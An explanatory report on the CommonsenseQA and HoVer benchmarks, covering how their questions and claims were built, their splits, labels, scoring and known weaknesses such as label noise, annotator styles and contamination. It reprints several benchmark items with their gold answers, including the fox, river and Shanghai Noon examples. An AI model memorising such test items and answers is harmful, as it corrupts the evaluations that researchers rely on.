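# CommonsenseQA and HoVer as tests of language models: what they measure and their known limitations

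## What are CommonsenseQA and HoVer, and what are they used to test?

CommonsenseQA and HoVer are benchmarks for computer programs that handle human language. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets research groups compare different models on the same material. CommonsenseQA, from 2018, consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday life that people can usually answer without looking anything up. HoVer, from 2020, consists of statements that a program has to check against Wikipedia, using facts from two, three or four articles.

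Their makers first tried them on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018 that is tiny by present standards. People now mostly run them on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. CommonsenseQA in particular is still in use. Inspect Evals' *CommonsenseQA*, a page in the UK government's collection of ready-made model tests, lets anyone run it with a single command, and the maintainers last updated it in February 2026. *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (2026) reuses the questions with compound options. For example, when asking what a fox that walked from the city into the forest was looking for, it offers "natural habitat AND shelter from disturbances" where the original offers "natural habitat".

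### Everyday knowledge without a text

Another fox question in CommonsenseQA is "Where would I not want a fox?" The dataset's official website, *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, 2021), lists five options: hen house, England, mountains, English hunt and California. The recorded answer is hen house.

The fox question comes with no passage, so a person answers it from knowing that foxes eat hens and that people who keep hens don't want them eaten. The wrong options, called distractors, are reasonable places to find a fox, since foxes do live in England and California and on mountains. Crowd workers wrote the CommonsenseQA questions from ConceptNet, a large graph of everyday concepts joined by relations such as AtLocation, the relation behind the fox question. A program that has only information about where foxes live therefore has little basis for choosing the answer. It must also account for the word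 "not" in the question and have some idea of what the speaker cares about.

In *COMMONSENSEQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) set out to measure how well a program can use prior knowledge that people take for granted. Their example is the question "Where was Simon when he heard the lawn mower?" People infer without being told that the mower was near Simon and probably outdoors. The researchers explain that a program that learns from web text might lack such knowledge because people seldom write down what everyone already knows, a tendency called reporting bias.

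Many question-answering tests existed in 2018, but most supplied a passage containing the answer, so a system could do well by locating it. Tests specifically of common sense were small. The Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to in carefully paired sentences, had 150 available examples, and COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, had 1,000. The larger tests had other problems. SWAG asks for the likeliest next event after a short description, and models like BERT reached human-level performance on it within months. In the Story Cloze Test, which asks for the right ending to a story, models scored well when they saw only the endings. Talmor and colleagues therefore wanted thousands of questions that people would find easy and the models of the day would find hard, with wrong options close enough to the right one that loose association would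 not be enough to answer correctly.

### Facts spread over several articles

HoVer's items are statements called claims. *HOVER* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) includes this example, given to its crowd workers: "Telos was an album by a band formed in Indianapolis." The claim does not name the band, so a reader can check it by looking up the album to find out who made it, then looking up the band to see where it formed. Each article that the check requires counts as one hop, so this is a two-hop claim. Workers made the three-hop and four-hop claims by replacing a name in a shorter claim with a description that the reader must look up in another article.

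According to *HoVer*, the dataset's website from UNC Chapel Hill and Verisk Analytics, a system receives only a claim and must find the relevant sentences in the whole of Wikipedia, then label the claim SUPPORTED or NOT-SUPPORTED. Jiang and colleagues use NOT-SUPPORTED both when the articles contradict the claim and when they don't settle it, so a true claim can be NOT-SUPPORTED if the articles leave part of it open. HoVer is therefore a test of factuality only in the narrow sense of whether certain articles support a claim.

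HoVer was created in response to misinformation and the need for systems that can check statements automatically. FEVER, an earlier dataset of claims to verify against Wikipedia, came closest to meeting that need, but more than 87% of its claims require only one article, whereas a claim in a newspaper or a post may draw on several sources. HotpotQA seemed more suitable because its questions were designed to require two articles each, but by 2019 other researchers had found that models could do well on such questions without combining articles. Most models also did worse when experimenters added decoy articles that made it harder to succeed by matching words.

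Jiang and colleagues therefore required that at least one of the articles a claim needs be hard to find by comparing its wording with the claim, so that a system has to go through another article to reach it. The Telos claim meets this requirement modestly, by leaving out the band's name. But HoVer's two-hop claims are HotpotQA questions turned into statements (this one began as a question about the city where the band formed), and they may well have inherited HotpotQA's weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues base their argument for HoVer mainly on the three-hop and four-hop claims.

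### From answers to scores

Each dataset marks one answer per item as correct, which researchers call the gold label. The gold label is "hen house" for the first fox question and SUPPORTED for the Telos claim. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the gold label. It doesn't measure the model's reasons, so a model that picks "hen house" by luck gets the same point as one that picks it because foxes eat hens.

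The accuracy that blind guessing would earn, on average, is the chance level. It is 20% with CommonsenseQA's five options and 50% with HoVer's two labels. Tel-Aviv University's *CommonsenseQA LeaderBoard* also lists a discontinued first version with three options per question, for which it would be 33%. Because the chance levels differ, equal scores on the two datasets do not amount to equal achievements. One simple correction is to work out how much of the distance between guessing and perfection a model has covered:

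(accuracy − chance level) / (100% − chance level)

An accuracy of 60% comes to 0.5 on CommonsenseQA and only 0.2 on HoVer.

HoVer's development and test sets each contain 2,000 claims per label, so a program that always gives the same answer scores 50% on either set as a whole. However, the labels are not exactly balanced for each number of hops. Of the 1,835 three-hop claims in the development set, 968 are SUPPORTED, so a program that always gave that answer would get about 53% of them right.

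HoVer also has a stricter measure called the HoVer score. A system gets credit for a claim only if it gives the right label and finds at least one supporting sentence in every article that the annotators marked as necessary. A system that only guesses labels would score close to zero, because it must also find those sentences in the whole of Wikipedia.

Benchmark makers usually divide their items into three splits: a training split for teaching a model, a development split for checking and adjusting it, and a test split for the final measurement. Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, lists 9,741 training, 1,221 development and 1,140 test questions for the released CommonsenseQA. The total, 12,102, is slightly lower than the 12,247 that Talmor and colleagues report in their paper. HoVer has 18,171 training claims and 4,000 in each of the other splits.

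To get an official test score on either dataset, researchers email their model's answers to the dataset's makers. This makes it harder to tune a model to the test, but scoring is slow (CommonsenseQA's makers offered it once every two weeks), so the development split is a tempting alternative. EvalScope's *commonsense qa*, a page in the manual of a model-testing toolkit, lists that split as the default. But the development answers are public, so they may be in a large language model's training data, a problem called contamination.

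The way a model is tested also matters. In 2018 the usual method was fine-tuning, in which experimenters take a model already trained on a large amount of text and update its weights by training it further on the benchmark's training split. Talmor and colleagues did this with BERT. They paired each question with each of its five options, had the model score every pair, and took the highest-scoring option as its answer.

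In prompting, the experimenter sends the model the question and options with an instruction and reads the reply, without changing the model's weights. *MITS* (2025), a paper on searching through possible chains of reasoning, uses a CommonsenseQA prompt with a question about a weasel that keeps getting at chicken eggs, an instruction to think step by step, and a request to put the final choice in square brackets. A prompted model depends on what it learned earlier and on following the instruction, so it may lose the point if it reasons well but leaves out the brackets. A fine-tuned model has seen thousands of questions from the same pool of writers and can pick up their habits along with any common sense.

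### When the score and the ability come apart

Some gold labels are wrong, a problem called label noise, which limits how high a meaningful score can be. If 5% of the labels in a test were wrong, a model with perfect knowledge would score about 95%, and a score well above that would be suspicious. Ambiguous items, for which careful people can defend more than one answer, are a less serious problem. The question about where one would not want a fox is arguably ambiguous, because someone who is fond of foxes might least like to see one at an English hunt.

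A shortcut is a pattern in the data that lets a model predict the gold label without the ability being tested. The same question may contain one. Foxes and hen houses appear together in stories and proverbs, so a program that ignored the word "not" and chose the option it most strongly connects with foxes could still pick the gold label. A single item can't show whether a program relies on shortcuts, so researchers look for them across a whole dataset with partial-input tests, which hide part of each item and check whether the rest is enough to predict the answer. The Story Cloze experiments with the stories removed were tests of this type. For HoVer, the natural version is to show a model the claim without the evidence.

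These problems all affect construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Label noise lowers it by marking good answers wrong, and shortcuts lower it by letting a model answer correctly without the ability being tested. Even when every item is sound, an experimenter can lower it by changing the task but still reporting results under the original test's name.

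### Why researchers use the two together

CommonsenseQA and HoVer were designed separately, but both are used in research on hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent statements that are false or have no basis in their sources. Researchers use them together to test whether a method for reducing hallucination helps with more than one kind of mistake. CommonsenseQA tests reasoning from background knowledge, and HoVer tests factual checking. For example, *Counterfactual Debating with Preset Stances for Hallucination Elimination of LLMs* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports results on both, along with two other datasets, for a method in which copies of a model defend assigned answers against a critic.

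They prompted their models without fine-tuning them. They report accuracy for CommonsenseQA and macro-F1 for HoVer. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for each label. Each score combines how often the model is right when it uses that label with how many of the claims that have that label it correctly identifies. A model that answers SUPPORTED to every claim scores badly on this measure.

Convenience was probably one reason for choosing these datasets, since a debate of this kind needs an answer for each debater to defend, and a dataset with two labels or five options supplies them. The connection with hallucination is looser than the pairing suggests. A model that answers "mountains" to the fox question shows poor judgement but doesn't make anything up. Fang and colleagues describe each HoVer item as a claim together with its supporting evidence. A model that receives the evidence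 doesn't have to search Wikipedia for it, and Jiang and colleagues built the dataset mainly to test that search.

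## How was CommonsenseQA built, and what does a question demand?

Talmor and colleagues chose the answers to CommonsenseQA before anyone wrote a question. They took small groups of related concepts from ConceptNet and paid crowd workers to write questions that would distinguish between the concepts in each group. They expected that a worker who had to distinguish a waterfall from a bridge would put some everyday knowledge into the question.

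### From a graph to a question

ConceptNet stores knowledge as triplets of a concept, a relation, and a second concept, such as (gambler, CapableOf, lose money). The researchers filtered its 32 million triplets down to 236,208. They kept 22 relations, dropping very general ones, such as RelatedTo, and ones that language researchers had already studied at length, such as IsA (a car is a vehicle). They also dropped triplets with a concept that was not in English or was longer than four words, and triplets whose two concepts had nearly the same spelling.

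They then looked for cases in which one relation joins the same starting concept to three others, as AtLocation joins river to waterfall, bridge and valley. They found about 43,000 such sets in ConceptNet. People find waterfalls, bridges and valleys along rivers, so the choice between them has to depend on the rest of the question. If the wrong options were random, such as trombone and Tuesday, the word "river" would be enough to identify waterfall as the answer.

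The researchers hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and showed them the word "river" and the three answers but not the relation that joined them. The workers wrote one question for each answer. Every question had to mention a river and fit its own answer but not the other two, which served as distractors. Workers also had to avoid words strongly linked to the answer, such as "open" when the answer was "door". They then picked a third distractor from ConceptNet that also had the same relation to "river", and made up a fourth that would look plausible but that people could easily reject.

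| Answer | What the worker asked | Distractor from ConceptNet | Distractor the worker made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| waterfall | where on a river an upright cup will catch water on a sunny day | pebble | mountain |
| bridge | where to stand on a river to see falling water and stay dry | stream | bottom |
| valley | where someone is who is crossing a river with wet feet and a dry body | bank | island |

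Because of how the questions are built, four of the five options have the same relation to "river" in ConceptNet, and the made-up one usually doesn't. A program that can look things up in the graph may be able to rule out one wrong option without understanding the question, which would raise the chance level from 20% to 25%. For this reason, Tel-Aviv University flags models on its leaderboard that use ConceptNet. Talmor (2021) has stopped accepting new entries from them, according to the dataset's official page, *Question Answering Challenge Targeting Commonsense Knowledge*.

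Two workers from a separate group checked each question. Each checker either picked an answer or marked the question as unanswerable. The researchers kept a question if at least one checker picked the gold label, a lenient rule because the other checker could disagree. Checking removed 15% of the questions.

Workers wrote 16,242 questions and 12,247 survived, a loss of nearly 25%. The checking step accounts for only about 2,400 of the roughly 4,000 missing questions. Talmor and colleagues don't explain the rest, but they accepted only writers who had at least 75% of their questions pass, and discarding the other writers' work may explain much of the difference. The cost was $0.33 per question, or about $4,000 for the whole dataset.

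### A few people wrote most of it

Ten of the dataset's 122 writers wrote more than 85% of the questions, which limits the range of phrasing. The instructions asked for varied language, and the questions do vary on the surface. Only 44% start with a word like "what" or "where", 7% use "if" to set up a hypothetical case, and about 5% tell a small story about a named person.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, examined whether this matters. Berant is also one of CommonsenseQA's makers, and the team had records of who wrote each of 11,096 examples. The most productive writer wrote 17.1% of them, and the top five together wrote about 70%. The researchers trained a small version of BERT to identify whether one of the top five had written an example, and if so, which one. Its F1 scores for the five ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 out of 1, so these writers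 have recognisable styles.

It is harder to say whether the writers' styles inflate accuracy. When the researchers told the model who had written each question, its accuracy rose from 53.6% to 55.3%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. They also trained models on questions from everyone except one of the top five writers, then tested them on that writer's questions. Compared with a random split of the same size, accuracy ranged from 3.8 points lower to 7.7 points higher, but these differences are hard to interpret because some writers produce easier questions than others. The clearest result came when the researchers replaced some of the training questions with a small share of the held-out writer's questions. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points for all five writers. A few examples should not have helped so much if the questions had simply been hard.

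Having few question writers can also narrow the content. In *Explain Yourself!*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) noticed that feminine pronouns appeared disproportionately in negative contexts in the first release. They didn't trace the pattern to particular workers, but a handful of people could easily have produced it.

### Reasoning, or knowing what goes with what?

The bridge question in the table shows the design working well. Falling water most obviously suggests a waterfall, but anyone standing on one gets wet. The reader has to notice the condition about staying dry and think of a place above the water instead.

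The valley question is different because the worker seems to have excluded the other two original answers and hoped that "valley" would fit. Someone on a bridge would have dry feet and someone in a waterfall would be soaked, but nothing about valleys makes feet wet. The distractor "bank" isn't obviously a worse answer than "valley".

Many other questions may work this way. Rajani and colleagues paid crowd workers to explain why the gold label was right for each question in the training and development splits, and the workers often did so by ruling out the other options. The researchers took this as a sign that people find many of the questions difficult to reason about. It could equally be a product of the writing task, since a writer with three related concepts in front of them may find it easier to exclude two than to describe one.

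To describe what the questions demand, Talmor and colleagues took 100 questions from the development split, wrote out the steps a person might take to reach each answer, and labelled each step with a skill.

| Skill | What the reader has to know | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | one thing appears near another | 41% |
| Cause and effect | one thing causes another | 23% |
| Has parts | one thing contains another as a part | 23% |
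| Purpose | one thing is the purpose of another | 18% |
| Is member of | one thing belongs to a larger class | 17% |
| Social | a convention links two things | 15% |
| Activity | people do one thing in the context of another | 8% |
| Definition | one thing defines another | 6% |
| Preconditions | one thing must hold before another can happen | 3% |

Questions used 1.75 skills on average, which means short chains of thought, often a single step. (The shares add up to only 154%, presumably because the table counts a skill once per question even when the question uses it twice.) The researchers labeled a route they found sensible and didn't record how people or models reached their answers. One could get to "hen house" in the fox question by several routes.

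The ConceptNet relation behind the question was AtLocation for 47.3% of questions, Causes for 17.3%, CapableOf for 9.4% and Antonym for 8.5%. These figures are at best a rough guide to what the questions ask about, because the writers never saw the relation and often asked about something else. For example, "What do audiences clap for?" came from AtLocation but is about social convention. Still, the 47.3% is close enough to the 41% for spatial skill to suggest that where things are usually found is the largest single topic in the dataset.

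Knowing where things are usually found, or why people do things, is knowledge of typical associations. One question on the official page is why people read gossip magazines, and its options include "entertained", "get information" and "learn". Each is true of somebody. The gold label is "entertained" because it is the most typical reason, and someone who didn't know what gossip magazines were like couldn't deduce it. *KagNet*, a 2019 paper discussed below, has a more debatable example about what constant travel to new places is likely to be. The gold label is "exhilarating" and "exhausting" is marked wrong, although the answer depends on the traveller's temperament.

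Some questions depend more on a feel for English than on experience of everyday life. In the sample question on Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "commonsense_qa"*, the reader has to complete a sentence about sanctions against a school by choosing the verb "ignore" rather than "enforce" or "avoid".

In *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, Do, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated that 27% of CommonsenseQA questions, give or take 9 percentage points, depend on what they call referenced knowledge rather than commonsense knowledge. That Washington is the capital of the United States is referenced knowledge, while that mountains are high is commonsense knowledge. One of the most telling signs of which kind a fact belongs to was whether a person could learn it from their own experience. The estimate is based on 100 questions from the development set, labelled by three research students who specialised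 in the topic.

Do and colleagues also tested ChatGPT, Mixtral and other language models of the time on both commonsense and referenced-knowledge questions. They drew these from CommonsenseQA and *CommonsenseQA 2.0*, which despite its name is a separate collection of 14,343 yes/no questions that players of a game wrote to mislead an AI. The models scored 4 to 7 points lower on the commonsense questions. Because 27% of CommonsenseQA questions rely on referenced knowledge, a gap of that size would raise a model's overall score on the test only one or two points above its score on the commonsense questions alone. A larger uncertainty is how much reasoning the other 73% require, and the results of the first models tested offer some evidence on that.

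### The first scores

Talmor and colleagues published their results for the five-option questions in 2019. The best model, the larger version of BERT, scored 55.9% after fine-tuning, and GPT, OpenAI's first model of that name, scored 45.5%. *KagNet* (2019), which describes a program that feeds paths through ConceptNet to a language model, also lists the scores of the older systems that Talmor's team tried. Most of these compared the question with each option using ready-made numerical representations of words, and they scored between 26% and 34%. One was a reading-comprehension program that received 100 Google search snippets for each option and scored 32%. Its low score fits the idea that people seldom write down what everyone knows, though a weak reading program would also have done badly with good snippets.

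People did much better. For an early version of the dataset with three options per question, Talmor and colleagues sampled 100 questions and had five crowd workers answer each, without screening or training them. The workers' majority vote was right on 95% of the questions, and their individual answers were right 89% of the time. The human figure for five options, which later papers usually quote, is 88.9%, again from 100 questions with five workers each. With so few questions, the true figure could be several points higher or lower. The workers were also unscreened and low-paid, and some were probably in a hurry. A model that scores above 89% has matched these workers but may still do worse than a careful person.

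After correcting for guessing, BERT scores 0.45 and people score 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect score. GPT scores 0.32 on both the three-option and five-option versions, although its raw accuracy was 54.8% on the first and 45.5% on the second. This suggests that the two extra distractors made lucky guesses rarer but did little else to make the test harder for GPT. The match may be partly coincidence, because the versions also differed in their questions and amount of training data.

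By August 2019, the *KagNet* researchers had fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model like BERT but trained on far more text, and it scored 77.5% on the development split, compared with BERT's 62.3%. Adding paths from ConceptNet had raised BERT's accuracy by about two points, but adding information from the graph raised RoBERTa's by less than a tenth of a point. The simplest explanation is that RoBERTa had already learned from the extra text most of the associations the graph could supply, and that BERT had scored lower because it lacked such knowledge. But training on more text may also make a model better at combining what it has learned, and accuracy can't separate the two effects.

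Fine-tuning makes scores harder to interpret. BERT scored 33% on *KagNet*'s held-out test set after training on 10% of the training questions, 50% after training on half, and 56% after training on all of them. The questions clearly helped, but BERT may have learned facts about the world, how to weigh options against each other, or the habits of ten prolific question writers. *CIKQA* (2022) raises this problem for commonsense datasets in general: nobody can tell whether a model trained on one has acquired knowledge, learned to make inferences, or both.

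The errors suggest that inference played some part. *KagNet* reports that its program could ignore a "not" and choose the opposite of the right answer, and that it struggled to compare several highly plausible options. CommonsenseQA seems to test mostly knowledge of what usually goes with what. Many questions add one short step of inference, such as applying a condition about staying dry, and a program that skips the step will get some of them wrong.

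### Versions and splits

Version 1.0 had 9,500 questions with three options each. To build it, the researchers searched Google for each question together with each option, and removed the question if the right answer appeared in its results much more often than the wrong answers appeared in theirs. This removed 2,988 questions and made the test noticeably harder for a program that read the search results, but hardly changed GPT's score. The published account of the five-option version omits this step. The current release, version 1.11, has 12,102 questions with five options each.

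Talmor and colleagues split the questions in two ways, each time using about 80% for training and 10% each for development and testing. The random split assigns questions by chance. The question-concept split, called the "question token split" on the website, keeps all questions about the same concept together, so a model tested on rivers has seen no river questions in training.

The random split was harder than the question-concept split, even though the model has already met many of its concepts in training. On version 1.0, the models that trained on the dataset mostly scored 4 to 12 points lower on the random split, and GPT got 54.8% against 66.8%. The researchers attribute this to how they built the question sets. If the waterfall question is in the training data and the bridge question is in the test, a model that has learned to connect rivers with waterfalls will choose a distractor.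 In principle the overlap could also help, because a model that had seen the waterfall and valley questions could work out that bridge was the remaining answer, but the models of 2018 showed no sign of doing this. The researchers made the random split the official one because it was harder.

| Split | Options | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, random | 3 | 7,610 | 950 | about 940 |
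| Version 1.11, random (official) | 5 | 9,741 | 1,221 | 1,140 |
| Version 1.11, in-house | 5 | 8,500 | 1,221 | 1,241 |

*Subgraph Retrieval Enhanced by Graph-Text Alignment for Commonsense Question Answering* (2024) still had to submit its predictions for scoring because the official test answers are not public. To avoid the wait for official results, *KagNet* created the in-house split, which sets aside 1,241 of the official training questions, whose answers are public, as a test set. Some later papers report results on both test sets.

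As a result, "test accuracy on CommonsenseQA" can refer to different sets of questions, and the number of questions is often the quickest way to tell which. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a study of how models reason internally, describes its 1,221 test questions as the original test split, but that is the size of the development split. Scores on the two splits can differ by several points. In the *KagNet* comparison, BERT scored 62.3% on the development questions and 56.7% on the official test. Rajani and colleagues saw a similar drop on version 1.0, from 72.6% to 64.7%, and the organisers told them that other models showed it too.

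## How was HoVer built, and what does a claim demand?

The crowd workers who wrote HoVer started from questions that other people had already written and answered, whereas those who wrote CommonsenseQA started from a few related words. Jiang and colleagues divided the work into three stages. First, workers turned each question and its answer into a claim and made some of the claims longer. Then workers and programs altered many of the claims so that they might no longer be true. Finally, workers labelled the results. One of the paper's examples, about the film *Shanghai Noon*, goes through all three stages.

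### From a question to a claim

The questions came from *HotpotQA*, for which Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles and asked for a question that needed both. In most cases one article linked to the other. For example, finding out when the singer of Radiohead was born requires identifying the singer as Thom Yorke and then looking up his birthday. The researchers call Yorke the bridge entity. About a quarter of the tasks asked for a comparison instead, such as whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from the same country. Workers also marked the sentences that settle each answer, and these became the gold evidence for HoVer's two-hop claims.

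HotpotQA has 112,779 questions, but rewriting them was expensive, so Jiang and colleagues used only about 12,000. They took all 7,405 questions in the development set and another 5,000 from the training set. Yang and colleagues had reserved the development set for questions that their program could not answer with confidence. More than half of HoVer's source questions had therefore already proved hard for a program, although that program dated from 2018.

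Workers merged each question with its answer into a single sentence, without adding or dropping any information. Three other workers checked each sentence, and the researchers kept it if at least two found it valid and complete. One claim is that *Shanghai Noon* was the first film by an American director who also made *Showtime*, *Failure to Launch* and *Marmaduke*. The article on the film identifies it as Tom Dey's directorial debut, and the article on Dey gives his nationality and his other films. Dey, whom the claim never names, is the bridge between the two articles. The researchers labelled these two-hop claims SUPPORTED without a further vote, since each one only restates a question and its known answer.

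### Adding hops by removing names

For the three-hop version, a worker replaced "Shanghai Noon" with "the film Roger Yuan appeared in". The article on Yuan, an actor and fight trainer, mentions the film, so a reader now has to start from Yuan, find the film, and then find its director.

The description doesn't identify a single film, because Yuan's article lists four. The reader has to try them until one fits the rest of the claim. *Baleen* (Khattab, Potts and Zaharia, 2021) describes a similar case, a claim that the MVP (most valuable player) of a game Red Flaherty umpired entered the Baseball Hall of Fame. Flaherty umpired in four World Series, and the gold evidence uses the one in 1965, whose MVP was Sandy Koufax. A program that picks 1958 instead will also find an MVP, but not the one in the gold evidence.

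For the fourth hop, the worker used an article about *Once Upon a Time in Vietnam*, a film that also starred Yuan. According to the instructions, the worker should have replaced Yuan's name with a description, such as "an actor in *Once Upon a Time in Vietnam*". The published claim instead keeps his name and adds the second film as an extra fact. Checking it requires a fourth article, but the claim includes that article's title and conceals no more than the three-hop version did. The number of hops is therefore only a rough guide to how hard the articles are to find.

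### Chains and stars

Jiang and colleagues chose the names to replace in two ways. Method 1 replaces the title of one of the claim's gold articles, as with *Shanghai Noon*. Method 2 replaces another name linked in one of those articles. In both, the researchers searched Wikipedia for articles that link to the name and offered the worker up to five to choose from. The worker had to describe the name briefly, using one sentence from the chosen article, and normally had to include that article's title in the claim. The researchers told workers not to check any facts.

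The choice of name determines how the articles connect. The researchers draw these connections as a reasoning graph, where each article is a point and a line joins two articles if one links to the other or the claim compares them. A two-hop claim has two points and one line. Method 1 extends this to a chain of three articles, and the middle one no longer appears by name in the claim.

Another example from the paper starts with the claim that Patrick Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion, a car introduced for the 2006 model year, in a NASCAR racing series. The three-hop version refers to him as the Rookie of the Year in the 1997 season of CART, another racing series. His article now comes between those on the car and the season in the chain. Workers extended this claim to four hops in three ways.

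| Name replaced | Description | Where the new article joins | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Fusion | the model of car that Trevor Bayne drives | the car, at one end | chain |
| 1997 CART season | the season that ended with the 1997 Marlboro 500 | the season, at the other end | chain |
| NASCAR | the group that held an event at the Saugus Speedway | Carpentier, in the middle | star |

The star-shaped graph needs Method 2 because Carpentier's name has already been replaced in the claim. Another article can be linked to his only through a different name in his article.

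These shapes make different demands on a search program. In both chains, the claim names the articles at the two ends but not the two in between. In the star, it names every article except Carpentier's. A program that looks up every name in the star claim will find three of the four gold articles straight away, although the dataset counts both the chain and star claims as four-hop.

The extra descriptions also make the claims long. Two-hop claims average 19 tokens (words or pieces of words), three-hop claims 24, and four-hop claims 32, compared with about nine for FEVER's claims. Workers had to spread the longer claims over several sentences linked by words like "he" or "the director", so a reader also has to work out who those words refer to.

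### Changing the claims

At this point nearly all the claims were presumably true, but a test also needs some that the evidence doesn't support. Jiang and colleagues therefore produced altered versions, which they call mutations.

| Change | Who made it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More specific | workers | Yuan "starred in" the film instead of "appeared in" it |
| More general | workers | "in the early 1900s" instead of "in 1907" |
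| New word | BERT | "producer" instead of "songwriter" |
| New name | a program | a "Danish" director instead of an "American" one |
| Negation | workers | an "imaginary" creature instead of a "true" one |

For the first two changes, a more specific claim has to imply the original, and the original has to imply a more general one. A true claim therefore stays true when a worker makes it more general, but a more specific version may go beyond the evidence. Workers could make up the added detail, but they could not change the titles of the gold articles, because the new claim was supposed to need the same evidence as the old one. They also could not swap one place for another, such as Manhattan for New York, because a reader would then need to know that Manhattan is in New York.

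The researchers relied on BERT to suggest replacement words because people kept choosing from the same small vocabulary. They hid a random word in a claim, used BERT to fill the gap, and kept the suggestion if it was related to the original word but not too similar to it. Three workers then checked whether each new claim made sense. The dataset includes only 500 of these claims.

The name-swapping program took replacements of the same type from the eight distracting paragraphs that come with each HotpotQA question, which Yang and colleagues had selected because they share words with the question. Some of the resulting claims are so absurd that a reader might reject them without opening an article. In one three-hop version of the *Shanghai Noon* claim, the director's credits include "Steve Jaggi" where the original has *Marmaduke*, and in a four-hop version they include the New York Times.

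In FEVER, most claims with a word like "not" were false, and models had learned to rely on that pattern. To reduce this risk in HoVer, Jiang and colleagues included only some negated two-hop claims and made sure 60% of those had no explicit negation word.

### What the labels mean

Five workers judged each altered claim and each original three-hop or four-hop claim against the gold articles, labeling it SUPPORTED, REFUTED or NOTENOUGHINFO. The researchers kept a claim if at least three workers agreed, and discarded 2,222 claims on which the vote split two, two and one.

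Workers could use their knowledge of English and common sense, but no other outside knowledge. If an article says Messi is the captain of Argentina's football team, they should accept a claim that he is its leader, because "captain" and "leader" mean much the same. They should not accept or reject a claim that he is the goalkeeper, since the article doesn't give his position. A claim that breaks common sense, such as one in which someone acts after their death, counts as REFUTED.

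The researchers merged "refuted" and "unproven" into one label, NOT-SUPPORTED, because workers often disagreed about which applied to a claim. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for HoVer* lists only the merged label in the released data, so users can't separate the two kinds of claim.

The *Shanghai Noon* mutations include both kinds. Dey's article describes him as American, which seems to contradict the "Danish" version. Yuan's article records only that he appeared in *Shanghai Noon*, so the claim that he starred in it is unproven. Even the Danish case is uncertain, because people can hold two nationalities. For that reason, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) advised the *FEVER* annotators not to mark "Shakira is Canadian" as refuted just because an article calls her Colombian.

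The example is also inconsistent. In the four-hop original, Yuan "starred in" *Once Upon a Time in Vietnam* and another film (*Shanghai Noon*), and the label is SUPPORTED, but the workers who judged the three-hop version had decided that the evidence did not support "starred".

HoVer also differs from FEVER in that its annotators saw only the gold articles, so a claim can be labeled NOT-SUPPORTED even though another Wikipedia article proves it. Thorne and colleagues let FEVER's annotators add any Wikipedia page as evidence, and reserved NOTENOUGHINFO for claims that nothing in Wikipedia could settle.

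This creates a mismatch with the task that models face, which Khattab and colleagues describe as answering "Supported" if the whole collection of articles contains enough evidence. If a program found an article that listed Yuan among the stars of *Shanghai Noon*, it would have good grounds to answer SUPPORTED, but its answer would be marked wrong.

Later papers have sometimes treated NOT-SUPPORTED as if it meant false. *ClaimPKG* (2025), which checks claims against a graph of facts, lists HoVer's 2,000 NOT-SUPPORTED development claims under "Refute". *ReflectFact* (2026), which has several AI agents check a claim together, also uses the EX-FEVER dataset and removes the "not enough info" claims from it for consistency with HoVer. Both datasets then have two labels, but HoVer still contains the kind of claim that *ReflectFact* removed from EX-FEVER.

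### How the claims are divided

The finished dataset has 26,171 claims. The test set is not broken down by number of hops in the published figures.

| Split | Hops | SUPPORTED | NOT-SUPPORTED | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2 | 6,496 | 2,556 | 9,052 |
| Training | 3 | 3,271 | 2,813 | 6,084 |
| Training | 4 | 1,256 | 1,779 | 3,035 |
| Development | 2 | 521 | 605 | 1,126 |
| Development | 3 | 968 | 867 | 1,835 |
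| Development | 4 | 511 | 528 | 1,039 |
| Test | all | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

The training claims are a poor match for the development claims. Half of the training claims have two hops, compared with 28% in the development set. Their labels also vary with the number of hops, with 72% of two-hop training claims labelled SUPPORTED but only 41% of four-hop ones. Since two-hop claims tend to be shorter, a model trained on this data could learn to answer SUPPORTED when a claim is short. This would lower its score on the development set, where 46% of the two-hop claims are SUPPORTED.

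### Finding the articles

To show how hard the task was in 2020, Jiang and colleagues built a four-stage program modelled on a leading system for FEVER. They released its code on GitHub.

1. A search ranks Wikipedia articles by TF-IDF, a method that looks for words and word pairs an article shares with the claim and gives more weight to rare ones. The top 20 articles go on to the next stage.
2. BERT reads each article alongside the claim and keeps up to five that seem related.
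3. A second BERT model picks out the relevant sentences from those articles.
4. A third reads the claim and the chosen sentences, then decides between SUPPORTED and NOT-SUPPORTED.

The system cannot recover an article that its search misses, so the researchers measured how often the search found every gold article for the SUPPORTED claims in the development set. Khattab and colleagues later ran their own system, Baleen, on the same claims.

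| Hops | TF-IDF, top 5 | TF-IDF, top 25 | TF-IDF, top 100 | Baleen, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.1% | 66.2% | 80.0% | 97.7% |
| 3 | 10.0% | 24.9% | 39.2% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 6.8% | 15.6% | 85.1% |

Jiang and colleagues took the steep fall in the TF-IDF columns as a sign that replacing names had worked. Longer claims require finding more articles, but that explains only a small part of the fall. If TF-IDF found each article independently, and as easily as it does for two-hop claims, its top 100 would contain all the gold articles for about 72% of three-hop claims and 64% of four-hop claims. The actual figures are 39% and 16%, so the articles for longer claims must be harder to find by matching words.

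Baleen searches in four rounds, keeping 25 articles from each. After every round it adds the most useful sentences to its query. For the Red Flaherty claim, it first finds Flaherty's article and adds the sentence about his World Series years. It can then search for the 1965 World Series, and after that for Koufax.

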